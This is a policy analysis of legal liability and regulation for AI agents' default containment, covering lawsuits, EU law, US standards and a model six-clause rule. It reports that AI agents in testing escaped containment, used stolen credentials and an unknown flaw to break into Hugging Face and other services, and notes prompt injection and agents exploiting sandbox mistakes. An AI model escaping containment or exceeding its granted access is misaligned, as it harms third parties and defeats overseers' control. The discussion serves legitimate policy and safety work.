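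Kolt doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents will work well on AI agents, which act fast and make decisions that people can't easily interpret. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, monitor their work or threaten to sue, but an AI agent has no salary to lose and may make hundreds more decisions by the time someone has reviewed one. Liability therefore has to work through the people who decide what the agent can do. In that sense it depends on containment, because a vendor facing a large claim needs a reliable way to prevent the next one.

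Desai and Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that AI agents should not have legal personhood and that humans remain responsible for what the agents do. They add that an agent usually acts through other companies' software, which can refuse its requests. A payment service, for example, can require confirmation before it moves money. They expect such technical limits to make rogue actions unlikely, and perhaps to prevent them better than rules do with human agents.

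The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. Services can refuse agents that request access openly, but OpenAI's test agents got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Third-party services therefore can't always provide the limits that a vendor left out.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The state isn't claiming damages for a victim, so it doesn't have to satisfy the rules that would cause difficulty for the wholesaler. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law is an interference with rights that a community shares.

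The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable flaws. The state says OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, for weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

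According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's published account, an automated alert on 19 July started the investigation. Both could be partly true, but the difference matters to a case about whether the company was monitoring its agents.

The missing safeguards seem to include hard limits like those containment provides. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of deploying the models with few or no technical guardrails. Johnson adds that METR, the research group that helped investigate the attack, has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

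California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The company told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One advantage a government has over private victims is that its power to demand documents can uncover incidents the victims may not know about.

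OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also cited OpenAI's detailed technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. His first point is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all confirmed break-ins of their own. It is a weaker answer to the charge of carelessness, because a danger every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

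The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants any profits from those practices, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, far less than OpenAI probably spent investigating the Hugging Face attack. If each of the 700 attacking agents counted, they would total $3.5 million. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson that was calculated that way.

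Even a complete victory for California would not directly settle what vendors must ship, because its case is about OpenAI's tests, which California contrasts with the company's better-protected public products. A victory could still affect what vendors promise. If a court finds that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure, a vendor should be wary of advertising a "sandboxed" agent that runs unsandboxed without warning when the sandbox can't start.

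A different state case may do more to settle whether AI is a product. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida is suing over harm connected with ChatGPT, with claims including negligence and strict liability. The case involves deaths and injuries, so the economic loss rule is a much smaller obstacle than it would be for a hacked wholesaler.

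### Who can claim in Europe

The European Union has gone further than any American state in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove carelessness. A court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and can take cybersecurity requirements into account. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

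Some of its other rules suit agents well. Vendors can't use a licence to exclude their liability. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes a victim because an outsider, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage. So if a prompt injection exploits a defect in an agent, the vendor can't pay the victim less by blaming an attacker nobody can find.

The list of who may claim is much narrower. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss or a leak of private information by itself.

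The wholesaler would get nothing under the directive because it is a company, and neither would Hugging Face if a shipped agent had attacked it. A person whose agent deleted the family photos could claim, and so could a stranger whose home server the agent wiped. Most of the third parties in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were companies, governments or people whose data might have leaked. The directive therefore adds little protection for the outsiders whose losses vendors can ignore, and more for users, whose losses vendors already have some reason to prevent.

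It also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover an agent like OpenClaw. Companies can still sue under each country's ordinary negligence law, but they usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

The directive could become more important if Europe required containment by default. Courts presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A victim would then have to prove little beyond the fact that the vendor shipped its agent with containment off.

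### Proposals to change who pays

In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration asked Congress to make software companies liable for insecure products. The legislation would stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that met a stated standard for secure development would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from some or all liability.

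Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity lawyer, proposed a way to combine the two halves in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). A minimum standard would list specific features that no product should have, such as a factory password shared by every unit. A company that shipped a product with any of them would be liable, however careful its process had been. Beyond that list, courts would examine design flaws much as they do in other products, but companies that followed sound coding practices would not be liable for flaws that are hard to detect.

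This fits agents fairly well, because default settings are easy to check and subtle sandbox flaws are hard to find. A legislature could put "runs commands with full network access on first use" on the list of forbidden features, while protecting a vendor whose well-built sandbox turned out to have an obscure flaw. Shavell's warning about compliance applies to that protection, since a vendor inside the safe harbour has less reason to look for the flaw. Dempsey limits the problem by denying the protection to any vendor that falls below the minimum.

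Two bills that Haykel examines rely more heavily on immunity. Under California's SB 813, private organizations would certify AI developers after an audit, and certified developers would gain a defence against suits for injury or property damage. Haykel objects that the certifiers would need customers and might compete for them by being lenient, as Ross Anderson observed evaluators doing when software vendors paid for their own security evaluations. The federal RISE Act would shift liability for an AI's errors from its developer to the licensed professionals who use it, such as doctors and engineers, provided that the developer publishes detailed documentation.

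The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead expand liability. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, let people sue over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings, and stop developers from using contracts to waive those rights. A deployer that substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it could also be liable.

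The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing strangers' losses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that this draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is almost exactly the wholesaler's case. But the developer of a model may not be the vendor that decides whether the sandbox is on by default. In Tsoy's model of the AI industry, this wouldn't matter much, because the developer would pass the cost of liability on to vendors through its fees. In practice, the developer would also need to charge more for models used in uncontained agents, or forbid such agents in its contracts. Otherwise a careful vendor would pay the same as a careless one.

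| Proposal | What it could do for the wholesaler | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy | Depends on the law Congress wrote | Congress has not passed such a law |
| Dempsey's minimum standard and safe harbour | Help if a forbidden default caused the break-in | A scholar's proposal |
| SB 813 | Give a certified developer a defence against its claim | Still a bill when Haykel wrote in August 2025 |
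| RISE Act | Little, unless the user was a licensed professional | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Make financial loss count as harm, though the bill mainly concerns individuals | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Make the model's developer liable | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Haykel also describes a more limited immunity, which would apply only to claims from people who had contracts with the vendor. Users and deployers who chose a certified agent would give up some of their right to sue, while strangers would keep all of theirs. This follows the economic argument closely, because only customers can switch products. Its weakness is that many customers don't know what they are choosing. For example, a freelancer who had never heard of the sandbox would lose a claim by choosing a certified agent, probably without having read the certificate.

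A no-fault fund would help some victims whom lawsuits don't help. Vendors would pay into it, and a victim would need to show only that an agent had caused a type of harm that the fund covered. Haykel points to the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The federal oil spill fund can pay claims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If a fund for agents did the same, someone in Scott Shambaugh's position could apply without first identifying the operator. The fund still wouldn't help victims who never discover that an agent was involved.

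If every vendor pays into the fund at the same rate, the fund absorbs the cost of a careless default and the vendor has less reason to fix it. If joining is voluntary, Haykel warns, the safest companies may leave to avoid subsidizing the others. A compulsory levy with a discount for agents shipped with containment on would deal with both problems, but setting the discount fairly would require knowing how much harm that default prevents.

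## What do secure-by-design campaigns and current law already ask for?

Damages and levies can give vendors a reason to change their defaults, but governments can also tell vendors directly what to ship. So far, governments have mostly given advice that vendors can legally ignore. The main exception is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require many downloaded agents to ship in a secure default configuration from December 2027. Nobody has yet defined what that means for an agent.

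### CISA's campaign

In April 2023 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, began urging software makers to build security into their products and turn it on by default. That October, NSA (2023) announced an expanded version of the guidance, written with the FBI and foreign partners. The update extended the principles to developers of AI models, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) noted that the guidelines were voluntary but described them as a first step toward making software companies liable for insecure products.

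Many products come with a "hardening guide", which tells customers how to make them secure. CISA objects that many organizations don't know these guides exist, while attackers can use them to find weak settings. The guidance's most useful idea is that vendors should build the hardening instructions into the default configuration and instead publish a "loosening guide", which would explain in plain language which protections a customer might remove and the risk of each change.

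This reversal keeps customers protected even if they ignore the guide, whereas ignoring a hardening guide leaves them exposed. Anthropic's instructions for turning on Claude Code's sandbox are a hardening guide. OpenAI's advice against Codex's "yolo" option is closer to a loosening guide, since the user starts out protected.

CISA also recommends fewer settings, because each one gives users another decision to make. It says the secure option should ideally be part of the product and that, where a choice is necessary, the default should protect against common threats. It also asks vendors to publish statistics on privileges that customers grant but never use. If agent vendors did this, we would know much more about how much unnecessary access their users grant.

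But the guidance leaves the customer's senior executives to balance security against other business needs. This could help an employer make a more informed choice. It does nothing for strangers, whose losses the executives have little reason to consider, and freelancers have no executives to consult. The guidance also mentions sandboxing only briefly, as a way to stop a flaw in one part of a program from compromising the rest.

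In May 2024, CISA turned some of this advice into a pledge, which 68 companies signed at its launch. Signatories promised to try to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- getting more customers to use a second login step besides a password
- reducing default passwords
- eliminating whole classes of software flaw
- getting more customers to install security updates
- publishing a policy that lets outsiders report flaws
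- publishing accurate records of flaws
- helping customers find evidence of intrusions

None of these goals limits what a program can do once it is running. A vendor could meet all seven and still ship an agent with full access to the user's computer. The pledge covered business software and cloud services but not consumer products. Each company could choose how to measure its progress.

More than 250 companies had signed the pledge by early 2025, but that count doesn't measure how much they changed. Amazon's cloud business, one of the first signatories, reported that over 750,000 of its customers' most powerful accounts had added a second login step between April and October 2024. That is a real improvement, but Amazon had announced in 2023, before the pledge existed, that it would start requiring the step. An independent comparison of signatories with similar companies that didn't sign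 would be better evidence, but such comparisons are hard to find.

The campaign has since lost much of its support inside the government. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of its leaders at CISA, left in April 2025, and the agency lost roughly a third of its staff that year. In January 2026 the White House stopped requiring federal agencies to collect a standard security declaration from their software suppliers. The campaign now consists mostly of its published guidance and whatever the signatories choose to continue. CISA still gives security advice, including the October 2026 practices for AI developers described below.

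### Britain's codes

Britain has two voluntary codes that are relevant to agents. One is its AI cybersecurity code, published in January 2025. Under one provision, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This would help protect the email accounts and databases that a sandbox doesn't. ETSI, a European standards body, later turned the code into a technical standard.

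The second code, from May 2025, is for companies that sell software to other organizations. It recommends that they follow secure-by-default principles throughout development, but doesn't specify settings for agents. Neither code has the legal force of Britain's ban on shared default passwords, so a vendor that shipped an agent with its sandbox off would at most have departed from good practice.

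### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. Manufacturers must ensure that each product will "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration" and that users can reset it to its original state. How this duty applies depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

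Other duties in the act matter for containment. Manufacturers must give attackers as few ways in as possible and reduce the impact of any incident. They must also minimize the harm their products do to the availability of other people's services. This last duty directly protects third parties, but only from disruption to their services. It would apply to an agent that overloaded a shop's website, but probably not to one that copied the shop's customer list.

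The risk assessment may cover more of third parties' losses. *Deep Dive Session Security Controls* (D'Amato, 2026) quotes the definition of a cyber threat that the act uses, which includes anything that could harm computer systems, their users "and other persons". A vendor that considered only its customers' losses would therefore have a poor assessment.

It is less clear whether the act covers an agent that does harm without an attacker. Prompt injection fits the act easily because an attacker exploits a weakness in the product. The agent in the earlier example, which broke into a wholesaler's server to look up prices, is a harder case. The act's definition of a cyber threat includes any damaging "event or action", which seems broad enough. But the act also defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a threat can exploit, and it is odd to describe an agent as exploiting a flaw in itself.

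The act covers the first two of the four questions about defaults raised at the start. It requires, in general terms, that protection exist and be on at first use. It specifies who may turn protection off only in a few cases, such as automatic updates. It has no explicit rule for a sandbox that can't start, but a vendor would have trouble defending a fail-open sandbox if its own risk assessment relied on the sandbox to make the product secure.

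European law will also require vendors to explain how changes to a product can affect data security. This amounts to a short version of the loosening guide that CISA recommends but does not require.

The vendor can't just decide that a sandbox is too annoying to be worthwhile. The European Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers must not base the risk assessment on cost, commercial strategy or their own tolerance for risk. They must assess whether the product reaches an appropriate level of security. If available measures can't achieve that, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. This is stricter than the earlier cost-benefit comparison, where two minutes of lost time a day could justify leaving a sandbox off. However, a regulator would probably give some weight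 to inconvenience when deciding what level is "appropriate".

The act allows an exception to the secure default only when a manufacturer and a business customer agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. According to Sorena, a compliance software company, the product must be fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business, and the agreement must be explicit. A bank that commissions its own agent could qualify, but an employer that buys 500 ordinary subscriptions to a coding agent probably couldn't. The employer's administrators could still change the settings afterwards.

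### Dates and penalties

Manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a page from cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the act. The requirement applies to products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

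These reports could fill some of the gaps in the incident record, because manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. But the reports go to government security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. A vendor might conclude that it needn't report an agent's attack on a stranger if the agent's own security remained intact.

The secure-default duty and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. Agents change so often that few are likely to keep this exemption for long. Ordinary updates don't count as substantial modifications, but an update can count if it adds new external connections or changes how data moves in ways the manufacturer hadn't assessed. According to Orrick, though, a manufacturer that modifies an older product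 doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance. A vendor might therefore argue that it can keep an old default that the update didn't affect.

The maximum fine for shipping an insecure default is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €250 million. A start-up faces the same €15 million maximum, although regulators must take its size into account. Regulators can also order a product off the market, which may worry a vendor more than a fine.

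Under the act, member states can't impose extra cybersecurity conditions on the products it covers. France, for example, couldn't require every agent sold there to have a sandbox switched on. A French ministry could still insist on a sandbox in the agents it buys.

### Which agents the act covers

Whether the act applies depends mostly on where the software runs and whether someone supplies it commercially. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, summarizes the Commission's guidance on installed and remote software. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators are likely to follow it.

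| Kind of agent | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A commercial coding agent that the user installs | Yes |
| A commercial agent supplied as a browser extension | Yes |
| An agent that the user reaches only through a website | Usually not |
| A commercial agent that one company builds around another's model | Yes, if users install it; the company that assembles it is the manufacturer |
| A free open-source agent that nobody makes money from | No |
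| An agent that a company uses only in its own tests | No, because the company hasn't put it on the market |

An installed agent usually depends on a model that runs elsewhere. If the vendor developed that model, or had someone develop it on its behalf, the act treats it as part of the product. Anthropic's model is part of Claude Code, for example, because Claude Code couldn't work without it. If a start-up's agent sends its prompts to a model that another company developed independently, the model is probably outside the product. The start-up is still responsible for the agent, and would have to account for the chance that the model will follow a hidden instruction, even though the start-up can't retrain it.

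This rule sensibly puts responsibility on the company that assembles the agent, which usually chooses its tools, permissions and defaults, and so can add a sandbox without the model developer's help. But the act may not apply at all to a company that runs the same agent on its own servers and lets customers use it through a browser. Separate EU rules cover the security of larger cloud companies, but they don't require a secure default for each product. This gap matters less for a user's files, which a hosted agent often can't reach, than for connected accounts and other people, since an agent can send email or attack a server just as well from the vendor's computers.

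Not all free software qualifies for the open-source exemption. Orrick explains that it can still count as commercial if its supplier uses it to make money from something else. OpenAI publishes the code for Codex's command-line program, but people mostly use it through a paid OpenAI service, so the law very likely covers Codex. The law doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes an agent and earns nothing from it. Accepting donations doesn't usually change that, unless they are in effect a charge for access.

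Organizations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties, and regulators can't fine them. A company that adapts a free agent and sells it has a manufacturer's full duties. The main rules could therefore apply to OpenClaw when a company sells a version of it but not when a hobbyist downloads it. The exemption protects volunteers who couldn't afford to comply, but it also covers some of the agents with the weakest defaults.

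### Who decides what "secure" means for an agent?

The act sets goals and leaves the technical details to standards. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not recognized any standard for this purpose by late July 2026.

In March 2026, D'Amato, who is helping to draft the general standard, presented a list of planned standards. It included standards for browsers, operating systems, password managers and internet-connected toys, but none for AI agents. Agent vendors will therefore mostly rely on the general standard, which is due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. D'Amato's outline of the general standard's controls has headings for default configurations and effects on outside services, but not for sandboxing.

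Sandboxing does come up in standards for related products. ETSI's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* covers the software that runs virtual machines and containers, which vendors use to build many sandboxes. It could make those sandboxes stronger, but it wouldn't require an agent to use one.

The browser standard may come closer, because browsers have long separated untrusted websites from each other and from the rest of the computer. A comment on an earlier draft, in ETSI's public files, suggested distinguishing such basic protections from optional extras. The August 2026 draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), has a chapter on secure default configuration. It is unclear whether the standard will cover agents built into browsers. At a March 2026 meeting of the web standards organization W3C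 (2026), a participant asked whether the definition of a browser included "agentic things".

Browsers also face stricter checks than ordinary software because the act lists them as "important" products. Coding and email agents aren't on that list, so their vendors can generally assess their own compliance.

Until a standard or a court settles the question, Anthropic could argue that auto mode makes Claude Code secure by default even with the sandbox off. A regulator could reply that Anthropic already has a working sandbox, that two rivals turn theirs on by default, and that a classifier can miss an attack that a network limit would stop. Both arguments are reasonable. The act will probably make it hard to sell an agent that runs any command without a sandbox or a review, but it is much less certain that vendors with a good classifier will have to add a sandbox.

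### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems mainly by their use, and puts further duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Its strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. An agent used for one of these purposes needs effective human oversight and protection against attacks. Its overseers must be able to stop it and must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, a problem close to approval fatigue. A coding agent or personal email assistant usually isn't high-risk. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

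Developers of the most powerful models have duties under EU law regardless of how their models are used. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that these developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe.

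The AI Act could cover the laboratory incidents that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out, but legal experts disagree about how far. One expert, Gianmarco Gori, told Soares that the AI Act is built around putting products on the market or into service. That makes it hard to say what the AI Office can do about a model that broke into someone's computer while its developer was still testing it. The Commission takes a broader view, and has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

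Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer fixes a problem. Such an order would be a form of egress control, but it would apply to the model's developer after something had gone wrong rather than to every vendor before its first sale. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could leave the sandbox off without breaching the duties that apply to the model.

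### American standards and the October practices

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST writes technical standards but cannot make vendors follow them. The law firm Pillsbury lists the initiative's first steps as a request for information on securing agents, a series of listening sessions, and a concept paper on identifying agents and authorizing their actions. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST blog series on the same subject.

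Work on identity and authorization could eventually help with the harms that sandboxes handle badly. If a bank or an email service can recognize an agent and see what its user has authorized, it can refuse everything else. But this work is preliminary and doesn't tell a vendor which protections to turn on. Pillsbury expects NIST's work to influence what large customers demand from suppliers, as the agency's earlier standards have. That would add to the existing demand from employers but help individual users less.

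A second set of recommendations is much more specific about containment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do something their operators neither asked for nor allowed. ("Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI.) The first practice covers technical controls:

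- Give an agent only the access its task requires.
- Limit its network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Restrict communication between agents to intended channels.
- Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their containment.
- Build a way to stop them quickly.

The other practices cover monitoring, evidence, shutdown, recovery and reporting. They include notifying the government and affected outsiders, and strengthening containment before restarting the agents.

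These recommendations correspond closely to the containment failures in the Hugging Face attack. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. They don't ask vendors to ship any particular default. The document's definition of an incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it treats the attacker's text as an instruction. The document is therefore a good model for a laboratory's containment, but it covers only part of what a customer's agent needs.

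### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices even if no law mentions AI agents. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC has applied this test to default settings before. In 2011 it accused FrostWire, a maker of file-sharing software, of configuring a phone app to share users' photos and other files publicly as soon as they set it up. FrostWire settled and agreed to stop using such defaults. In 2016 the FTC settled a case against the router maker ASUS, which it had brought partly because the default settings in one of ASUS's setup wizards gave anyone on the internet access to files on users' storage drives.

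A vendor that shipped an agent with its sandbox off would have a better defense than FrostWire, because unsandboxed commands make the agent more useful, whereas few people wanted to publish their photos. The vendor could also argue that users could avoid the injury by turning the sandbox on. But a stranger whose personal data the agent takes can't turn it on, so the unfairness test suits harm to outsiders fairly well, at least when they are consumers. It suits harm to a large company with a damaged server less well.

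The FTC's main weakness is that it works case by case, usually after complaints or an investigation, and generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. Its orders also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable data security without saying what the company had to do. An order to keep a sandbox on by default would avoid that problem, but it would bind only one vendor.

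CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The investigation could produce evidence about how vendors choose their safeguards, but the subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law.

### Congress and the states

Congress had three major proposals for regulating advanced AI by early December 2026, and none was law. According to Transformer's comparison that month, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would require:

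- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

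These proposals focus on models, but containment depends largely on the product around the model. A regulator that approves models could perhaps require the developer to ship its own agent with a sandbox. Another vendor could still build an uncontained agent on the same model, unless the conditions of approval also covered the developer's customers.

State laws already bind some developers but mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

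A developer could comply with California's law by publishing an accurate framework and still leave its agent's sandbox off. The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The wholesaler's $40,000 loss would fall far below that threshold, and wouldn't count as a critical safety incident just because an agent caused it. Disclosure may still deter careless testing, but it provides little information about the ordinary harms a default sandbox would prevent.

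### China and Singapore

China's government has given its most direct advice on agent permissions in response to OpenClaw. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured OpenClaw installations could expose users to attacks and data leaks. It advised organizations to check whether their agents were reachable from the internet and to tighten access controls. This advice was for the people running the agents, much like a hardening guide. China's binding rules for AI services mostly concern content, labeling and data, and it is hard to find a national rule that sets an agent's default permissions.

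Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends that organizations limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, and decide which actions need human approval. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much after it has worked well for a while. The framework is more specific to agents than most of the other guidance, but it leaves much of the work to deployers, who may have less expertise than the vendor.

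| Instrument | Binding? | Does it apply to agents? | Does it reach default settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2023 guidance | No | Yes, as software | Yes, in general terms |
| CISA's 2024 pledge | No | Only agents sold as business software | Mainly passwords and logins |
| UK software and AI codes | No | Yes | In general terms |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Most commercial agents that users install | Yes, but with no standard for agents |
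| EU AI Act | Yes | Agents in high-risk uses, and the developers of powerful models | Not directly |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | Yes | No set default so far |
| October 2026 practices | No | Mainly agents in training and testing | No, though they recommend containment |
| FTC's unfairness power | Yes | Yes | Yes, one company at a time |
| Three congressional proposals | Not law | Mainly through the models | Not directly |
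| State disclosure laws | Yes | Through the largest model developers | No |
| China's OpenClaw warning | No | Yes | No, it advises the people running agents |
| Singapore's agent framework | No | Yes | Mainly through deployers' choices |

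## What would a workable requirement say?

None of the campaigns and laws described so far specifies what an agent must be unable to do when a customer first opens it. A law that did might have six clauses. This draft is only an illustration, not an existing bill:

1. The rule covers any company that supplies a working agent in the course of business, if the agent can run commands, use a customer's accounts or contact outside computers. The company that sets the defaults customers receive is the vendor.
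2. At first use, the agent can change files only in folders the customer has chosen, contact only listed network destinations, and use only the credentials its task needs. A preset cap limits the messages it can send, the money it can spend and the online records it can delete.
3. The vendor may use any technique, but the limits must hold whatever the model's output is.
4. Only the customer, or the customer's administrator, may loosen a limit. An exception covers one site, folder, account or recipient. Anything broader expires after a day.
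5. If a limit cannot start, the actions it restricts do not run.
6. The vendor publishes its defaults, and a regulator may test them on an ordinary copy of the product.

### What companies and advocates have asked for

The best record of opinion on such rules is the set of replies to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which in January invited advice on measuring and improving agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarized more than 80 substantive replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.

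Filers largely agreed about techniques. Sandboxing and narrow permissions were among the controls they recommended most often. Several filers, including the Frontier Model Forum and the agent vendor Perplexity, wanted at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Perplexity has a lot at stake because its agents have millions of users, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*.

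Making any of this compulsory has much less support. Trade associations such as BSA and TechNet asked for voluntary guidance, as did the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026). In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum thanked NIST for developing voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Oh Lam list no filer who asked for a law requiring containment by default. But NIST can't impose such a law, so people who want one had little reason to ask it for one.

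Anthropic (2026) argued against "prescriptive technical mandates" and said market incentives are broadly aligned with better security, because large companies demand it. Later in the filing, it said that incentives among makers of tools for agents reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both statements can be true, since a bank can insist on limits that a freelancer connecting an agent to a calendar probably won't ask for.

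The strictest proposals came from the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) called for sandboxes that fail closed, network access only to authorized destinations, permissions that expire, and human approval for any action that is irreversible or affects outsiders. Mallah suggested that NIST draft standards for these measures or encourage others to do so.

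Some supporters think standards would help the industry grow. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue that companies and government agencies are delaying their use of agents because they fear security failures. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument, reporting wide agreement among respondents that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. *Agent Security RFI*, a filing from the Center for a New American Security, warned that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach.

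This is a good argument for standards that a cautious buyer can check, but a weaker one for a compulsory default, because a buyer who isn't worried will adopt agents anyway. Crovitz and colleagues make a similar distinction. They propose voluntary guidance on sandboxing that each organization can adapt, and reserve compulsory minimum standards for large AI developers, covering areas such as training data, staff and data centers.

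Whether a standard is voluntary or compulsory may matter less than it seems. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. That would put pressure on vendors with large customers and money to lose, but much less on those that sell cheap agents to hobbyists.

### Who has to comply

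Clause 1 puts the duty on the company that chooses the defaults, since that company can change them for every customer at once. The clause does not exempt small vendors, because a start-up's agent is as capable of attacking a server as OpenAI's agent if both use the same model.

One objection to a mandate is that it would favor large firms. ACT, a trade group for app makers, told NIST that guidance designed around the largest companies could exclude small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but don't see a major problem yet, because no layer of the industry is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the rules. They are more worried that an official standard could give a lasting advantage to whichever company's design it adopts.

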